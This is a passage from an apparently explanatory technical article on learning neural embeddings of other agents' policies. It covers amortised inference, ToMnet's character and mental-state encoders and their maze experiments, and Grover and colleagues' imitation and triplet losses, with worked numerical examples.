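# Learning representations of other agents' policies with neural encoders

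## What it means to learn a representation of another agent

Agent modelling is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to predict what other agents, whether programs, robots or people, will do from a record of their behaviour. For example, in one cooking game, two players share a small kitchen and earn points for every soup they serve. One player has never met the other, and watches this stranger spend a minute carrying onions to the nearer of two pots and walking past a pile of dirty plates without touching it. When a soup is ready, the player has to guess whether the stranger will fetch a plate or go back for more onions. If the guess is wrong, both players may reach for a plate, or neither may.

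Two neural networks can make this guess together. One compresses the minute of play into a short list of numbers, and the other uses that list and the current scene to make the prediction.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The *state* is everything true of the kitchen at one moment, such as where the players stand and what each pot contains. An *action* is one move, and a *reward* is the number of points that follows it. A *policy* is an agent's rule for turning what it observes into probabilities of actions. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one round of play, or episode. A reinforcement learning algorithm lets an agent play many episodes and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The usual aim is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at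 successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent often sees only part of the state, a condition known as *partial observability*. For example, an agent may head for a pantry shelf that is already empty because a wall blocks its view. Poker is the classic case, because no player can see the others' cards. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that partial observability makes modelling much harder, because agents act on private information.

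The stranger here is the *modelled agent*, the agent whose behaviour is to be represented. The *observer* builds the representation. An observer that also acts in the same environment, like the partner at the other pot, is an *ego agent*.

### An encoder and a decoder

Albrecht and Stone define a model of an agent as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, or whether it plays aggressively. The neural approach splits this function in two. An *encoder* f turns one or more trajectories into a vector z = f(τ₁, …, τₙ), the modelled agent's *embedding*. A *decoder* g takes z and the current state s and outputs the prediction, for instance a probability g(a | s, z) for each action a.

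Training needs an *agent population*, a set of policies to draw examples from. The training program picks an agent from the population, feeds some of its trajectories to the encoder, and passes the resulting z to the decoder together with states from another episode by the same agent. The loss is −Σ log g(aₜ | sₜ, z), summed over the steps t of that episode, and it is small when the decoder gives high probability to the agent's actual actions. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it. No label identifies the agent, so z can lower the loss only by carrying information that persists across episodes, such as a habit of using the nearer pot. The *prediction target* can also be future states or rewards instead of actions.

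An encoder compresses an agent's habits into a vector z because a table of them would become unmanageably large. Albrecht and Stone note that a table conditioned on the last n observations, each with m possible values, can need mⁿ separate action distributions. With ten observations of twenty possible values each, that is about ten trillion distributions for a single agent. With an encoder, one set of weights serves the whole population and only z differs between agents, so a new agent needs a new vector but no retraining. An ego agent can also take z as an extra input to its own policy and so play differently with different partners.

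### Paying for inference in advance

Working out an agent's character from its behaviour is a problem of statistical inference. An observer starts with expectations about agents in general (a *prior*) and revises them after seeing what this one does (giving a *posterior*). Many classical methods repeat the whole calculation for each new agent, whereas an encoder performs *amortised inference*. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, trace the word to accounting, where it means writing off the initial cost of an asset bit by bit. An encoder similarly spreads the computation used in training over many later cases. Each new case then needs only a forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output with its weights unchanged. For estimating the parameters of statistical models, Zammit-Mangion and colleagues put the typical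 speedup at a hundredfold or more.

Training one network up front, rather than fitting each case separately, saves time only if there are enough cases. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) gives an example from another field. Its network took 30 hours to train and then at most a minute per task, while the older method took about 30 minutes per task. Over 360 tasks, the totals were 36 hours and 180 hours. At those rates, the network saves time overall after about 62 tasks.

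Amortising suits an observer in a game that keeps bringing new partners, because the observer also has to respond while the episode is still running. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, gave speed as their reason for amortising. They treat the problem as *meta-learning*, in which practice on many agents makes the network quick to adapt to the next one. They describe the trained weights as acting as the prior and the embedding of a particular agent as acting as the posterior.

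Training can take a lot of data, though. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relays a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet, the network built by Rabinowitz and colleagues, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to take in 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn the same way. The training also doesn't cover every agent the encoder might meet. *Posterior SBC* (2025) lists the lack of performance guarantees when real data differ from the training data among the most pressing problems of amortised estimators. For example, if a cook plays unlike anyone in the training population, the encoder still returns a vector, which may look ordinary.

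People also seem to amortise inference, in a looser sense. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked 146 people to judge which officers in a hierarchy had defected. People's answers to a hard question correlated with their answers to an easier question contained in it (r = 0.28), but only when the easier question came first. This is the reuse of a stored result, which is more limited than training a network to answer every possible question.

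### Other ways to model a stranger

*Type-based reasoning* assumes the observer already has a list of the types of cook it might meet, and gives each type a prior probability. After every action, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that type had assigned to the action, then rescales so that the total is one. If two types start at even odds, and one fetches an onion nine times in ten while the other does so twice in ten, a single trip for an onion raises the first type to 82 per cent and a second trip raises it to 95. The method is attractive because it is this fast, and a type can be anything that outputs action probabilities. However, Albrecht and Stone point out that the observer cannot tell from its beliefs whether the list is wrong. Suppose a cook only washes dishes, which one type does 1 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. After five washes the method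 is 97 per cent confident in the second type, which is a terrible description of this cook. A list does less harm if its types are close to the true ones. In a grid-world pursuit game that Albrecht and Stone cite, the ego agent could do well without the true types on its list, so long as the list held similar ones.

*Inverse planning* starts from goals instead of ready-made behaviours. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) assumes that agents plan approximately rationally. A planning algorithm gives the probability of the observed actions under each goal, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given those actions: P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal). In the version in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is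 that of the best plan beginning with the action. A high β describes a near-perfect planner, and a β close to zero describes one who moves almost at random. *Bayesian theory of mind* extends the calculation to beliefs. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) derives a joint posterior over an agent's goal and its beliefs at each step. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is closely related. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes it as recovering a reward function under which the observed behaviour is approximately optimal.

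All this planning takes computation each time the model is used. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their model on a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks and the observer guesses the word. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. Exact inference has to simulate a planner for each word, so the computation grows with the number of goals times the planning budget times the number of steps. With their budget of 100, the largest case takes about 80,000 units of search per move. They instead proposed a handful of plausible words and discarded those for which the agent's moves would be irrational, which came close to the exact method's accuracy with much less computation. Inverse planning yields an explicit goal, and the planner can work out behaviour for goals absent from the training data. But it depends on the assumption of rationality, and even a sound planner may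 not narrow the possibilities to one goal. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone in a restaurant kitchen who sends a cook for two raw eggs could be making a frittata or a soufflé.

An agent can also adapt to an unfamiliar partner without building a separate model of it. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each time step to the next, and reinforcement learning can train that state to register the partner's habits because doing so earns reward. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *implicit* modelling for methods that maximise reward without having to identify the other player's strategy. The designer doesn't have to decide what to predict about the partner or how to feed the prediction into the policy. However, the hidden state mixes whatever it holds about the partner with other information, such as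 the layout of the kitchen and the timing of the soup in a cooking game. An observer that only watches also can't use this method, because it earns no reward.

### A phrase from psychology

Much of the work on predicting agents is called *theory of mind*, a term from the study of apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he imputes mental states, such as purpose, knowledge or belief, to himself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because they can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem involving heavy cement blocks.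 Premack and Woodruff favoured the view that she understood what the actor wanted and knew. They conceded that this experiment could not settle the question, because she might have completed a familiar sequence or picked what she would have done herself.

Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) judged the evidence solid that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but found no evidence yet that they understand false beliefs. *Chimpanzee minds* questions whether chimpanzees understand mental states at all. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair may recognise a "threat display" and expect a blow, without any idea of what the other animal thinks. The same doubt applies to encoders. An embedding that predicts a cook's next move may represent a goal or a belief, or only a pattern of behaviour that tends to come before that move.

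Rabinowitz and colleagues borrowed the term "theory of mind" because people understand one another without estimating the activity of anybody's neurons. They use abstractions such as desires and beliefs, which are judged by how useful they are for prediction and planning. An encoder is in a similar position because it has access to an agent's behaviour but not to its internal parameters. The term is still loosely defined, however. Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that researchers chose their techniques before anyone had rigorously defined the problem, and so solved only parts of it.

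### From fictitious play to deep networks

The simplest opponent model comes from *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951. Each player assumes that the other will keep choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far. In 1967, Harsanyi extended game theory to players who hold beliefs about one another's types. Chess programs mostly planned against a perfect opponent until researchers saw that real players have weaknesses worth exploiting. The term "opponent modelling" comes from those competitive games, and many still use it for modelling agents of any sort. Davidson trained a neural network in 1999 to predict the actions of poker players, and in 2007 Lockett and colleagues used one to describe an opponent as a mixture of opponents specified in advance.

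He et al. (2016) brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning. They started from a deep Q-network, which estimates the total reward to expect after each action, and added a second network that turns features of the opponent into a hidden representation. One variant joins this representation to the representation of the state. Another, a mixture of experts, uses it to weight the estimates of several expert networks, each of which can specialise in one kind of opponent. The baseline treated the opponent as part of the world. That is harmless if the opponent never changes its policy, because the average effect of its actions in each state then stays fixed, like the rules of the game.

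In the soccer game, played on a 6 × 9 grid, the opponent chose at random between an attacking and a defending mode before each match. Average reward late in training was 0.616 for the baseline, 0.660 for the joined network and 0.675 for the mixture of experts. The whole gain came from matches against the attacker, where the baseline scored 0.811 and the two new networks scored 0.875 and 0.870. A network trained on attackers alone scored close to that, at 0.897. Against the defender, the baseline scored very slightly higher than the new networks. In quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players buzz in before the question ends, the agents faced logged human play from an online site. The mixture of experts averaged 1.29 points against 0.95 for the baseline, and it did much better against cautious players, who leave time to wait for another clue.

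He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict the opponent's actions as well as the reward. This raised the joined network's quiz bowl score from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the mixture of experts' score from 1.29 to 1.00, so explicit prediction did not always help. *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su and colleagues, 2018) later described a network that outperformed both a plain and a recurrent deep Q-network at soccer, with teammates as well as opponents.

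The inputs to the 2016 opponent network were statistics that He and colleagues picked by hand, such as how often the opponent lost the ball or how early it tended to buzz. They suggested feeding raw actions to a recurrent network instead, and in 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to form its embeddings directly from recorded trajectories.

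## ToMnet: an observer network that learns to characterise agents

ToMnet predicts how agents will move around a *gridworld*, here a maze of 11 × 11 squares with a few walls and several coloured objects. On each turn an agent steps up, down, left or right, or stays where it is, and it consumes an object by walking onto it. ToMnet receives recordings of a single agent in some past episodes, each in a different maze, and sometimes the opening moves of a new episode. From these it predicts what the agent will do next in the new maze.

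### Two encoders and a decoder

An agent's next move depends partly on lasting habits and partly on what has happened so far in the current episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave ToMnet two encoders. The *character net* f reads the past episodes τ₁, …, τₙ one at a time and adds up the results:

e_char = f(τ₁) + … + f(τₙ)

The character net receives each recorded step as a stack of 11 × 11 grids, with one for the walls, one for the agent, one for each object and five for the action. A convolutional network processes each step. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps, then processes the episode in order and outputs two or eight numbers.

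Adding the episodes together makes their order irrelevant, lets the same network handle one episode or ten, and gives an agent with no recorded past a vector of zeros. The sum also grows with more evidence, so five episodes of heading for the blue object can push the vector further from zero than one episode does, whereas an average would stay in the same place.

The *mental state net* g reads the current episode up to the previous step, along with the character embedding:

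e_mental = g(τ_current, e_char)

The mental state net outputs 32 values for every square of the maze, 3,872 in total, while the character embedding has at most eight. Because this output keeps the layout of the maze, it can record which corners the agent has already visited. Rabinowitz and colleagues named the net for its intended role, but it is trained only to improve predictions, so its output need not represent beliefs or desires.

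The decoder is the *prediction net*. It takes both embeddings and the current state xₜ, and its first output is a probability π̂ for each of the five actions. As before, the loss is the negative log-probability of the agent's actual action aₜ:

L_action = −log π̂(aₜ | xₜ, e_char, e_mental)

With natural logarithms, an observer that assigns equal probability to each of the five actions has a loss of 1.61, and one that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the true action has a loss of 0.11.

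The prediction net also estimates which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode. If cₖ is 1 when the agent consumes object k and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is

L_objects = −Σₖ log p(cₖ | xₜ, e_char, e_mental)

The last output is a map of where the agent will spend its time, known as the *successor representation*. Each visit to a square adds to that square's value, and later visits add less:

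SR(s) = (1/Z) Σ_d γ^d · 1[the agent is on square s after d more steps]

Here γ is a discount factor and Z makes the values add up to one. Suppose an agent spends the present step on square A and the next two on square B, and γ is 0.5. The visits are weighted 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.43. ToMnet predicts three such maps, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, covering horizons from the next couple of moves to most of the episode. The loss for each map is the cross-entropy −Σₛ SR(s) log ŜR(s), where ŜR is the predicted map.

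The total loss weights the action, object and map predictions equally. Gradient descent trains all three networks together, so the character embedding takes whatever form most helps the prediction net, even if people can't interpret it.

### Why training on many agents is meta-learning

ToMnet is trained on one agent after another, and its character embedding starts from zero for each. All that remains from the previous agent is a small change in the weights, which has to be useful for agents in general. ToMnet thus learns about an individual agent through the embedding, while its weights slowly improve at this kind of learning.

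Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out why such training leads towards Bayesian inference. Their argument is about sequence prediction in general, but it carries over to agents easily. Let h be everything the observer has seen of an agent. An observer that doesn't know which agent it is watching can do no better, on average, than to predict

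p*(a | h) = Σᵢ P(agent i | h) × πᵢ(a | s)

This is a weighted average of the policies in the population, where each policy's weight is the probability, given h, that it belongs to the observed agent. Any other predictor q has a higher expected loss. The excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p* to q, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p*. Training only to reduce prediction loss therefore pushes the network towards p*, even though Bayes' rule is not programmed into it.

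*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, including Neil Rabinowitz, 2019) describes this as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem. The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent p* and training gets close to the minimum. It also defines "best" relative to one population of agents, and an observer that is ideal for that population can be terrible for another.

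### Random agents, where the right answer is known

The simplest agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues built ignore the maze. Each has fixed probabilities for its five actions. These probabilities come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to one, and its concentration parameter a controls how uneven they are. With a = 0.01, nearly every agent has one action that it takes almost all the time. With a = 3, the probabilities are much more even. Agents with the same concentration parameter belong to the same *species*, in Rabinowitz and colleagues' terminology.

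For these agents the best possible prediction has a simple formula. If an observer has seen N actions and n of them were "left", the probability that the next one is "left" is

(n + a) / (N + 5a)

The formula treats the observer as if it had seen every action a times before it started watching. With no observations, it gives each action a probability of 0.20, whatever the species. After that, the same evidence leads to very different predictions because the species have different priors. After a single "left", the probability of another is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 if a = 0.01, but only 4/16 = 0.25 if a = 3. After five "lefts" in a row, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40.

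Rabinowitz and colleagues sampled 1,000 training agents from each species and trained a separate ToMnet on each species. They left out the mental state net, since these agents have no changing state to track. ToMnet received between zero and ten past actions and predicted one more. Its predictions came close to the formula's, including in how they differed between species. They didn't find this surprising, given what was already known about meta-learning. They included the experiment to make the point that the first step in reasoning about another agent is an inference problem.

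They also tested each ToMnet on species it had not trained on, and the predictions got worse. The formula gives a rough idea of how much worse they can get. Suppose an observer expects agents with a = 0.01 and sees a single action from an agent with a = 3. It gives a probability of 0.96 to the agent repeating that action, but the agent will do so only a quarter of the time. The observer's expected loss is 3.50, more than twice the 1.61 from random guessing. The opposite mistake is milder. An observer that expects a = 3 and sees an agent with a = 0.01 has an expected loss of 1.40, which is worse than the 0.21 it would have if it expected the correct value but still better than random guessing.

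Training on a mixture of species removes much of the problem, because ToMnet can then infer the species as well. Suppose half the agents are near-deterministic (a = 0.01) and half have a = 3. An agent's first action does not change these odds, because both species are equally likely to produce it. If the second action repeats the first, the probability that the agent is near-deterministic rises from 50 to 79 per cent. If the second action differs, the probability falls to 5 per cent. ToMnet learned to approximate this two-level inference too, with no change to its architecture.

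The formula uses nothing about the past except the action counts, so a good embedding needs to hold only those. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave this ToMnet a two-dimensional embedding and plotted it. Agents fanned out from one another in directions that matched their most frequent action. Two coordinates can't lay out five counts separately, so the plot shows a compressed version of them. (In this one experiment an LSTM combined the past episodes, instead of a sum, although a sum is exactly how one would keep a count.)

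Later work has looked inside networks trained in the same way. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks with known best answers, including a Dirichlet task with three outcomes. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and a second small network could translate between the LSTM's internal state and the counts that the ideal predictor keeps. The translation is weaker evidence than the predictions, because in many of the tasks an untrained network's internal states matched the ideal states about as well. This is probably because even random recurrent weights preserve much of their input.

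A network can also predict well by memorising the agents in its training set. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on balls drawn from urns. Each urn's mix of balls was drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so an urn is equivalent to a random agent. When there were few urns, the transformers behaved as if they were identifying which training urn the balls came from. When there were many, they followed the general counting rule. At intermediate numbers, they started with the counting rule and drifted towards memorisation as training went on. An encoder trained for a long time on a small population of agents could well memorise them too, and only a test on new agents would reveal it.

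### Agents that want something

The next agents had goals. Each maze contained four objects, and consuming one earned a reward and ended the episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's rewards from a Dirichlet distribution with a = 0.01, so almost all the reward was on one favourite object. Every move carried a penalty of 0.01, and walking into a wall carried a penalty of 0.05. The agents saw the whole maze and computed the best route by *value iteration*, an exact planning method.

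After one full past episode, ToMnet's predictions for a new maze broadly matched what the agents did. In a harder version, it was given only one move from each of up to ten past episodes. With no past moves, it still did better than chance because all these agents share some behaviours, such as leaving corners. An agent walled in with one object will also consume that object to end the episode and avoid further penalties for moving. As more moves were provided, ToMnet inferred the agent's favourite object and its predictions improved.

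Rabinowitz and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that ToMnet's results were comparable to those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes from the start that agents plan to maximise reward. They expect ToMnet to need more data than that method when agents do behave like noisy planners, because it has to learn this from data, but it can also handle agents that don't plan. ToMnet doesn't need an explicit reward function, yet a two-dimensional embedding sorted the agents by favourite object, even when the next action was the only prediction target.

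In a third version, 20 per cent of the agents had a penalty of 0.5 per move instead of 0.01. A favourite object ten moves away is still worth about 0.9 to an ordinary agent but about −4 to a high-penalty agent, so the high-penalty agents generally took whatever was closest. An agent that walks past nearby objects to reach a distant orange one must want the orange one. But if it takes the nearest object, which is green, it may like green or it may only be avoiding the penalty for moving. An ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest of four objects about a quarter of the time, so seeing an agent take the nearest object raises the probability that it is a high-penalty agent from 20 per cent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50 per cent.

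ToMnet's predictions followed this pattern after a single episode. If the agent had taken a long route to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object from anywhere in a new maze. If the route had been short, it mostly predicted that the agent would go to a nearby object.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Agents that learn by trial and error take less tidy routes than agents that plan, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network agents. *Blind* agents couldn't see the maze. They received only their own previous action and reward, which they could remember. *Sighted agents without memory* saw a 5 × 5 window around themselves and reacted to it. *Sighted agents with memory* had the same window and an LSTM. To earn the full reward, an agent had to reach a subgoal and then consume its preferred object. Consuming anything else first ended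 the episode.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each set came from 30 separately trained networks, ten for each of three kinds of agent, with different random starting weights. Each network provided four agents with different preferred objects, because the researchers swapped the objects in its input, so that an agent that had learned to seek blue now sought pink. The agents in each set were therefore less varied than 120 separately trained networks would be.

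ToMnet received four past episodes and the current episode up to a random point. To find out what each encoder contributed, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions of ToMnet with neither encoder, with only one, and with both. They then *shuffled* the embeddings in the full version, giving each agent's embedding to another agent in the same batch of 16 and leaving everything else unchanged. The losses on the test agents were as follows (lower is better).

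| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, all embeddings shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

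Both encoders help, and each supplies something the other doesn't. A loss of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.33 for the true action, and a loss of 0.73 to a probability of 0.48. The character net accounts for most of the gain in predicting objects, as one would expect if it registers a lasting preference. It also seems to help ToMnet generalise. With the mental state net alone, the action loss was 0.83 on the training agents and 0.98 on new ones. With both encoders, it was 0.72 and 0.73. The small gap between these last two losses is good evidence that ToMnet had not just memorised its 120 training agents, although the new agents were of the same three kinds.

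Removing an encoder and shuffling its output test different things. The version without a character net could learn to use other information during training, so its loss of 0.98 shows how much the character net adds that nothing else can replace. Shuffling happens after training, when the prediction net already relies on the embedding. It more than doubled the action loss, to 1.69, which shows that the embeddings differ between agents and that the prediction net uses them. This loss is worse than the 1.61 of random guessing because the shuffled embeddings led ToMnet to make confident predictions about the wrong agent.

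Shuffling therefore shows that the embedding holds information specific to the agent and that the predictions depend on it. The size of the effect is less informative, because shuffling can pair the character embedding of a blind agent with the current episode of a sighted one. This combination never occurs in training, so some of the rise in loss may come from the unfamiliar input. The test also does not identify what the embedding holds, since the loss could rise whether it encoded a preference for blue, a tendency to turn right at walls or a habit of wandering.

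Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin doubt that ToMnet learns much more than agents' habits. They rebuilt it as ToMnet-N (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), removing the mental state net, which they thought encouraged shortcuts, and training on more varied maps. ToMnet-N predicted trajectories accurately, but they attribute this mainly to pattern recognition. Their paper is better read as an argument than as a finding, because it gives no accuracy figures and no experiment that would distinguish pattern recognition from the inference of mental states.

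### Making the embedding readable

With the random and goal-seeking agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues could plot a two-dimensional embedding and see what it had captured. With the trained agents, two dimensions gave poor predictions. Eight dimensions worked, but the researchers could find no structure in them. They attributed this to the depth of the prediction net and the lack of any pressure to keep the embedding simple. A deep prediction net can decode almost any embedding. For example, one embedding might put the agent's kind on one axis and its preference on another, while a second mixes the two on every axis. The net can use either equally well, and the loss does not favour the one a person could read.

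They fixed this with a *variational information bottleneck*, a technique from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. The technique aims to learn a representation Z of an input X that keeps as much information as possible about a target Y while keeping little about X. Training maximises I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how strongly information about X is penalised. Neither mutual information term is easy to compute for a neural network, so Alemi and colleagues derived an approximation that gradient descent can optimise.

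In ToMnet the character net no longer outputs a single point. For each dimension of the embedding it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the prediction net receives a random sample from that bell curve. The loss gains an extra term, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bell curve and a standard one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one dimension the divergence is

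(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

A dimension that carries no information about the agent can match the standard normal distribution and add no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8, which adds 0.038 to the loss at β = 0.01, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. The mental state embedding has the same kind of bottleneck. Rabinowitz and colleagues started β at zero and raised it to 0.01 over 500,000 training steps, so that ToMnet could learn to predict before the penalty reached full strength.

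Setting β too high is risky. When Alemi and colleagues classified handwritten digits, the best setting reduced the error rate from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent, but errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, because too little information got through to tell ten digits apart. Identifying one of ToMnet's agents takes a similar amount of information. There are three kinds of agent, and each of the two kinds that can see has four possible preferences, so identifying an agent takes about 2.9 bits, compared with 3.3 for a digit.

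Four of the eight dimensions in ToMnet's embedding fell back to the standard curve and carried no information. Two others separated the three kinds of agent, and the last two separated the four preferred objects. For blind agents, the preference dimensions also stayed at the standard curve, as they should, because a blind agent can't steer towards an object it can't see, so its behaviour gives no clue to its preference.

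Blind agents may also help explain why the bottleneck separated the factors as well as compressing them. For these agents, the character net's output has to specify the agent's kind precisely while leaving its preference uncertain. The net outputs a separate standard deviation for each axis, so it cannot represent uncertainty along a diagonal. It can therefore encode a precise kind and an uncertain preference with a low bottleneck penalty only if the two lie on different axes.

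In the embedding, the sighted agents without memory formed two clusters where Rabinowitz and colleagues had expected one. To find out why, they fed the centre of each cluster to the prediction net and compared the predicted moves. Agents in one cluster followed walls by the left-hand rule and those in the other by the right-hand rule, two classic ways to explore a maze without memory. Nobody had programmed these rules or labelled the agents that used them. This is the best evidence in the paper that an encoder can discover something about a population, though people had to work out what the clusters meant.

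It is unclear how far such neat results would carry over to other agents. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without supervision unless the model and the data are already biased in a helpful direction. ToMnet's data and prediction task both made the separation much easier. Every kind of agent had every preference in equal numbers, because the preferences came from swapping the inputs. ToMnet also had to predict which object each agent would consume, which is close to a label for the preference when the agent can see. If most blue-seekers were also wall-followers, the same bottleneck might well put both traits on one axis.

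The embedding can also separate agents only to the extent that they behave differently. In a later experiment, the agents' views ranged from none to a 9 × 9 window. The embedding clearly distinguished blind agents from those with a 3 × 3 view, but hardly distinguished 7 × 7 from 9 × 9. Agents with the two largest views behave alike, so the observer had little evidence to tell them apart and would have gained little by doing so.

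Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) object in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that even a tidy embedding of this kind has no guaranteed connection to beliefs or desires, and that nobody can edit an individual belief or desire in it and see what changes. Their network has separate outputs for an agent's beliefs and preferences. It needs the true beliefs and preferences as training labels, which are available in a simulation but not for people in a real city.

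### The limits of the design

All of these experiments took place in 11 × 11 mazes with at most six walls, where moves always had their intended effect and only one agent was present. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose these simple worlds because they allow more control, and left richer ones, such as three-dimensional scenes, for future work. They did not systematically tune the architecture, so the losses are not the lowest that a network of this type could reach.

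ToMnet was trained on a lot of data for such small worlds. Every ToMnet except the one for random agents trained on 2 million batches of 16 samples, or 32 million samples, the figure in Jara-Ettinger's comparison with infants. With 120 trained agents in the population, each agent appeared more than 250,000 times. No human partner will supply that much behaviour, though a simulator can. The conference paper lists better data efficiency as one of the improvements still needed.

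ToMnet also received the whole maze and every action as input, even when the agent could see only a few squares. This suits the paper's experiments on false beliefs, which require the observer to have information that the agent missed. But a player in a real game usually has a partial view too, and may have to model a partner who has gone behind a wall.

ToMnet only observes, so its predictions can't change what happens in the maze, and the agents it watches don't react to it. The 2018 experiments therefore can't show whether a character embedding would help a player cooperate or win, although Grover and colleagues gave embeddings of other agents to an acting agent in the same year. Later systems use versions of ToMnet inside players. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one in the cooking game Overcooked to predict a partner's intentions, such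 as picking up an onion, from labels that the game supplies. *ToMCAT* (2025) keeps the three networks but also feeds them a profile of the observer, because teammates behave differently depending on whom they are playing with.

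## Embeddings trained by imitation and by telling agents apart

ToMnet learns whatever character embedding improves its predictions. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) instead sets two requirements. The embedding of one episode should help a decoder imitate the same agent in a different episode, and it should lie closer to embeddings of that agent's other episodes than to embeddings of other agents' episodes.

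Their encoder is simpler than ToMnet's. A small network turns each observation-action pair into a vector, and the embedding is the average of these vectors over the episode. Because an average doesn't depend on the order of the steps, the embedding can capture how often a wrestler charges at a nearby opponent, but not that the wrestler always feints first, unless the feint is still visible in the observation when the charge begins.

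### Imitating an agent in another episode

For each agent, the training program draws two different episodes, e₁ and e₂. The decoder π predicts each action a in e₁ from the observation o and the embedding f(e₂):

L_imitation = −Σ log π(a | o, f(e₂)), summed over the steps of e₁

This is *behavioural cloning* (learning to copy recorded actions) with the embedding as an extra input. The encoder reads a different episode from the one the decoder must reproduce. If both used the same episode, the encoder could lower the loss by storing chance events from it, such as the opponent falling over early on.

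All the agents share one decoder, so without embeddings it would learn only the average of the population. For example, if half the agents pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the decoder would give each direction a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 every time. An embedding that records the agent's preferred side can bring that loss close to zero.

### Telling agents apart

Training that pulls matching embeddings together and pushes the others apart is called *contrastive learning*. Grover and colleagues used a version with three episodes at a time, known as a *triplet loss*. The reference and positive episodes come from the same agent, and the negative episode comes from a different one. If d_pos is the distance from the reference embedding to the positive one, and d_neg is the distance from the reference to the negative one, the loss is

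L_identity = (1 + exp(d_neg − d_pos))⁻²

If the other agent's episode is 2 away and the same agent's episode is 0.5 away, the loss is (1 + e^1.5)⁻², or 0.03. It is 0.25 if the distances are equal and 0.67 if they are swapped. The loss never goes above 1 and changes little once two agents are far apart, so training mostly separates agents that the encoder still confuses.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. Distances of 10 and 8.5 also give a loss of 0.03, although episodes from the same agent that lie 8.5 apart hardly form a cluster.

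The combined loss for agent i is

L = L_imitation + λ Σ L_identity, summed over all the other agents

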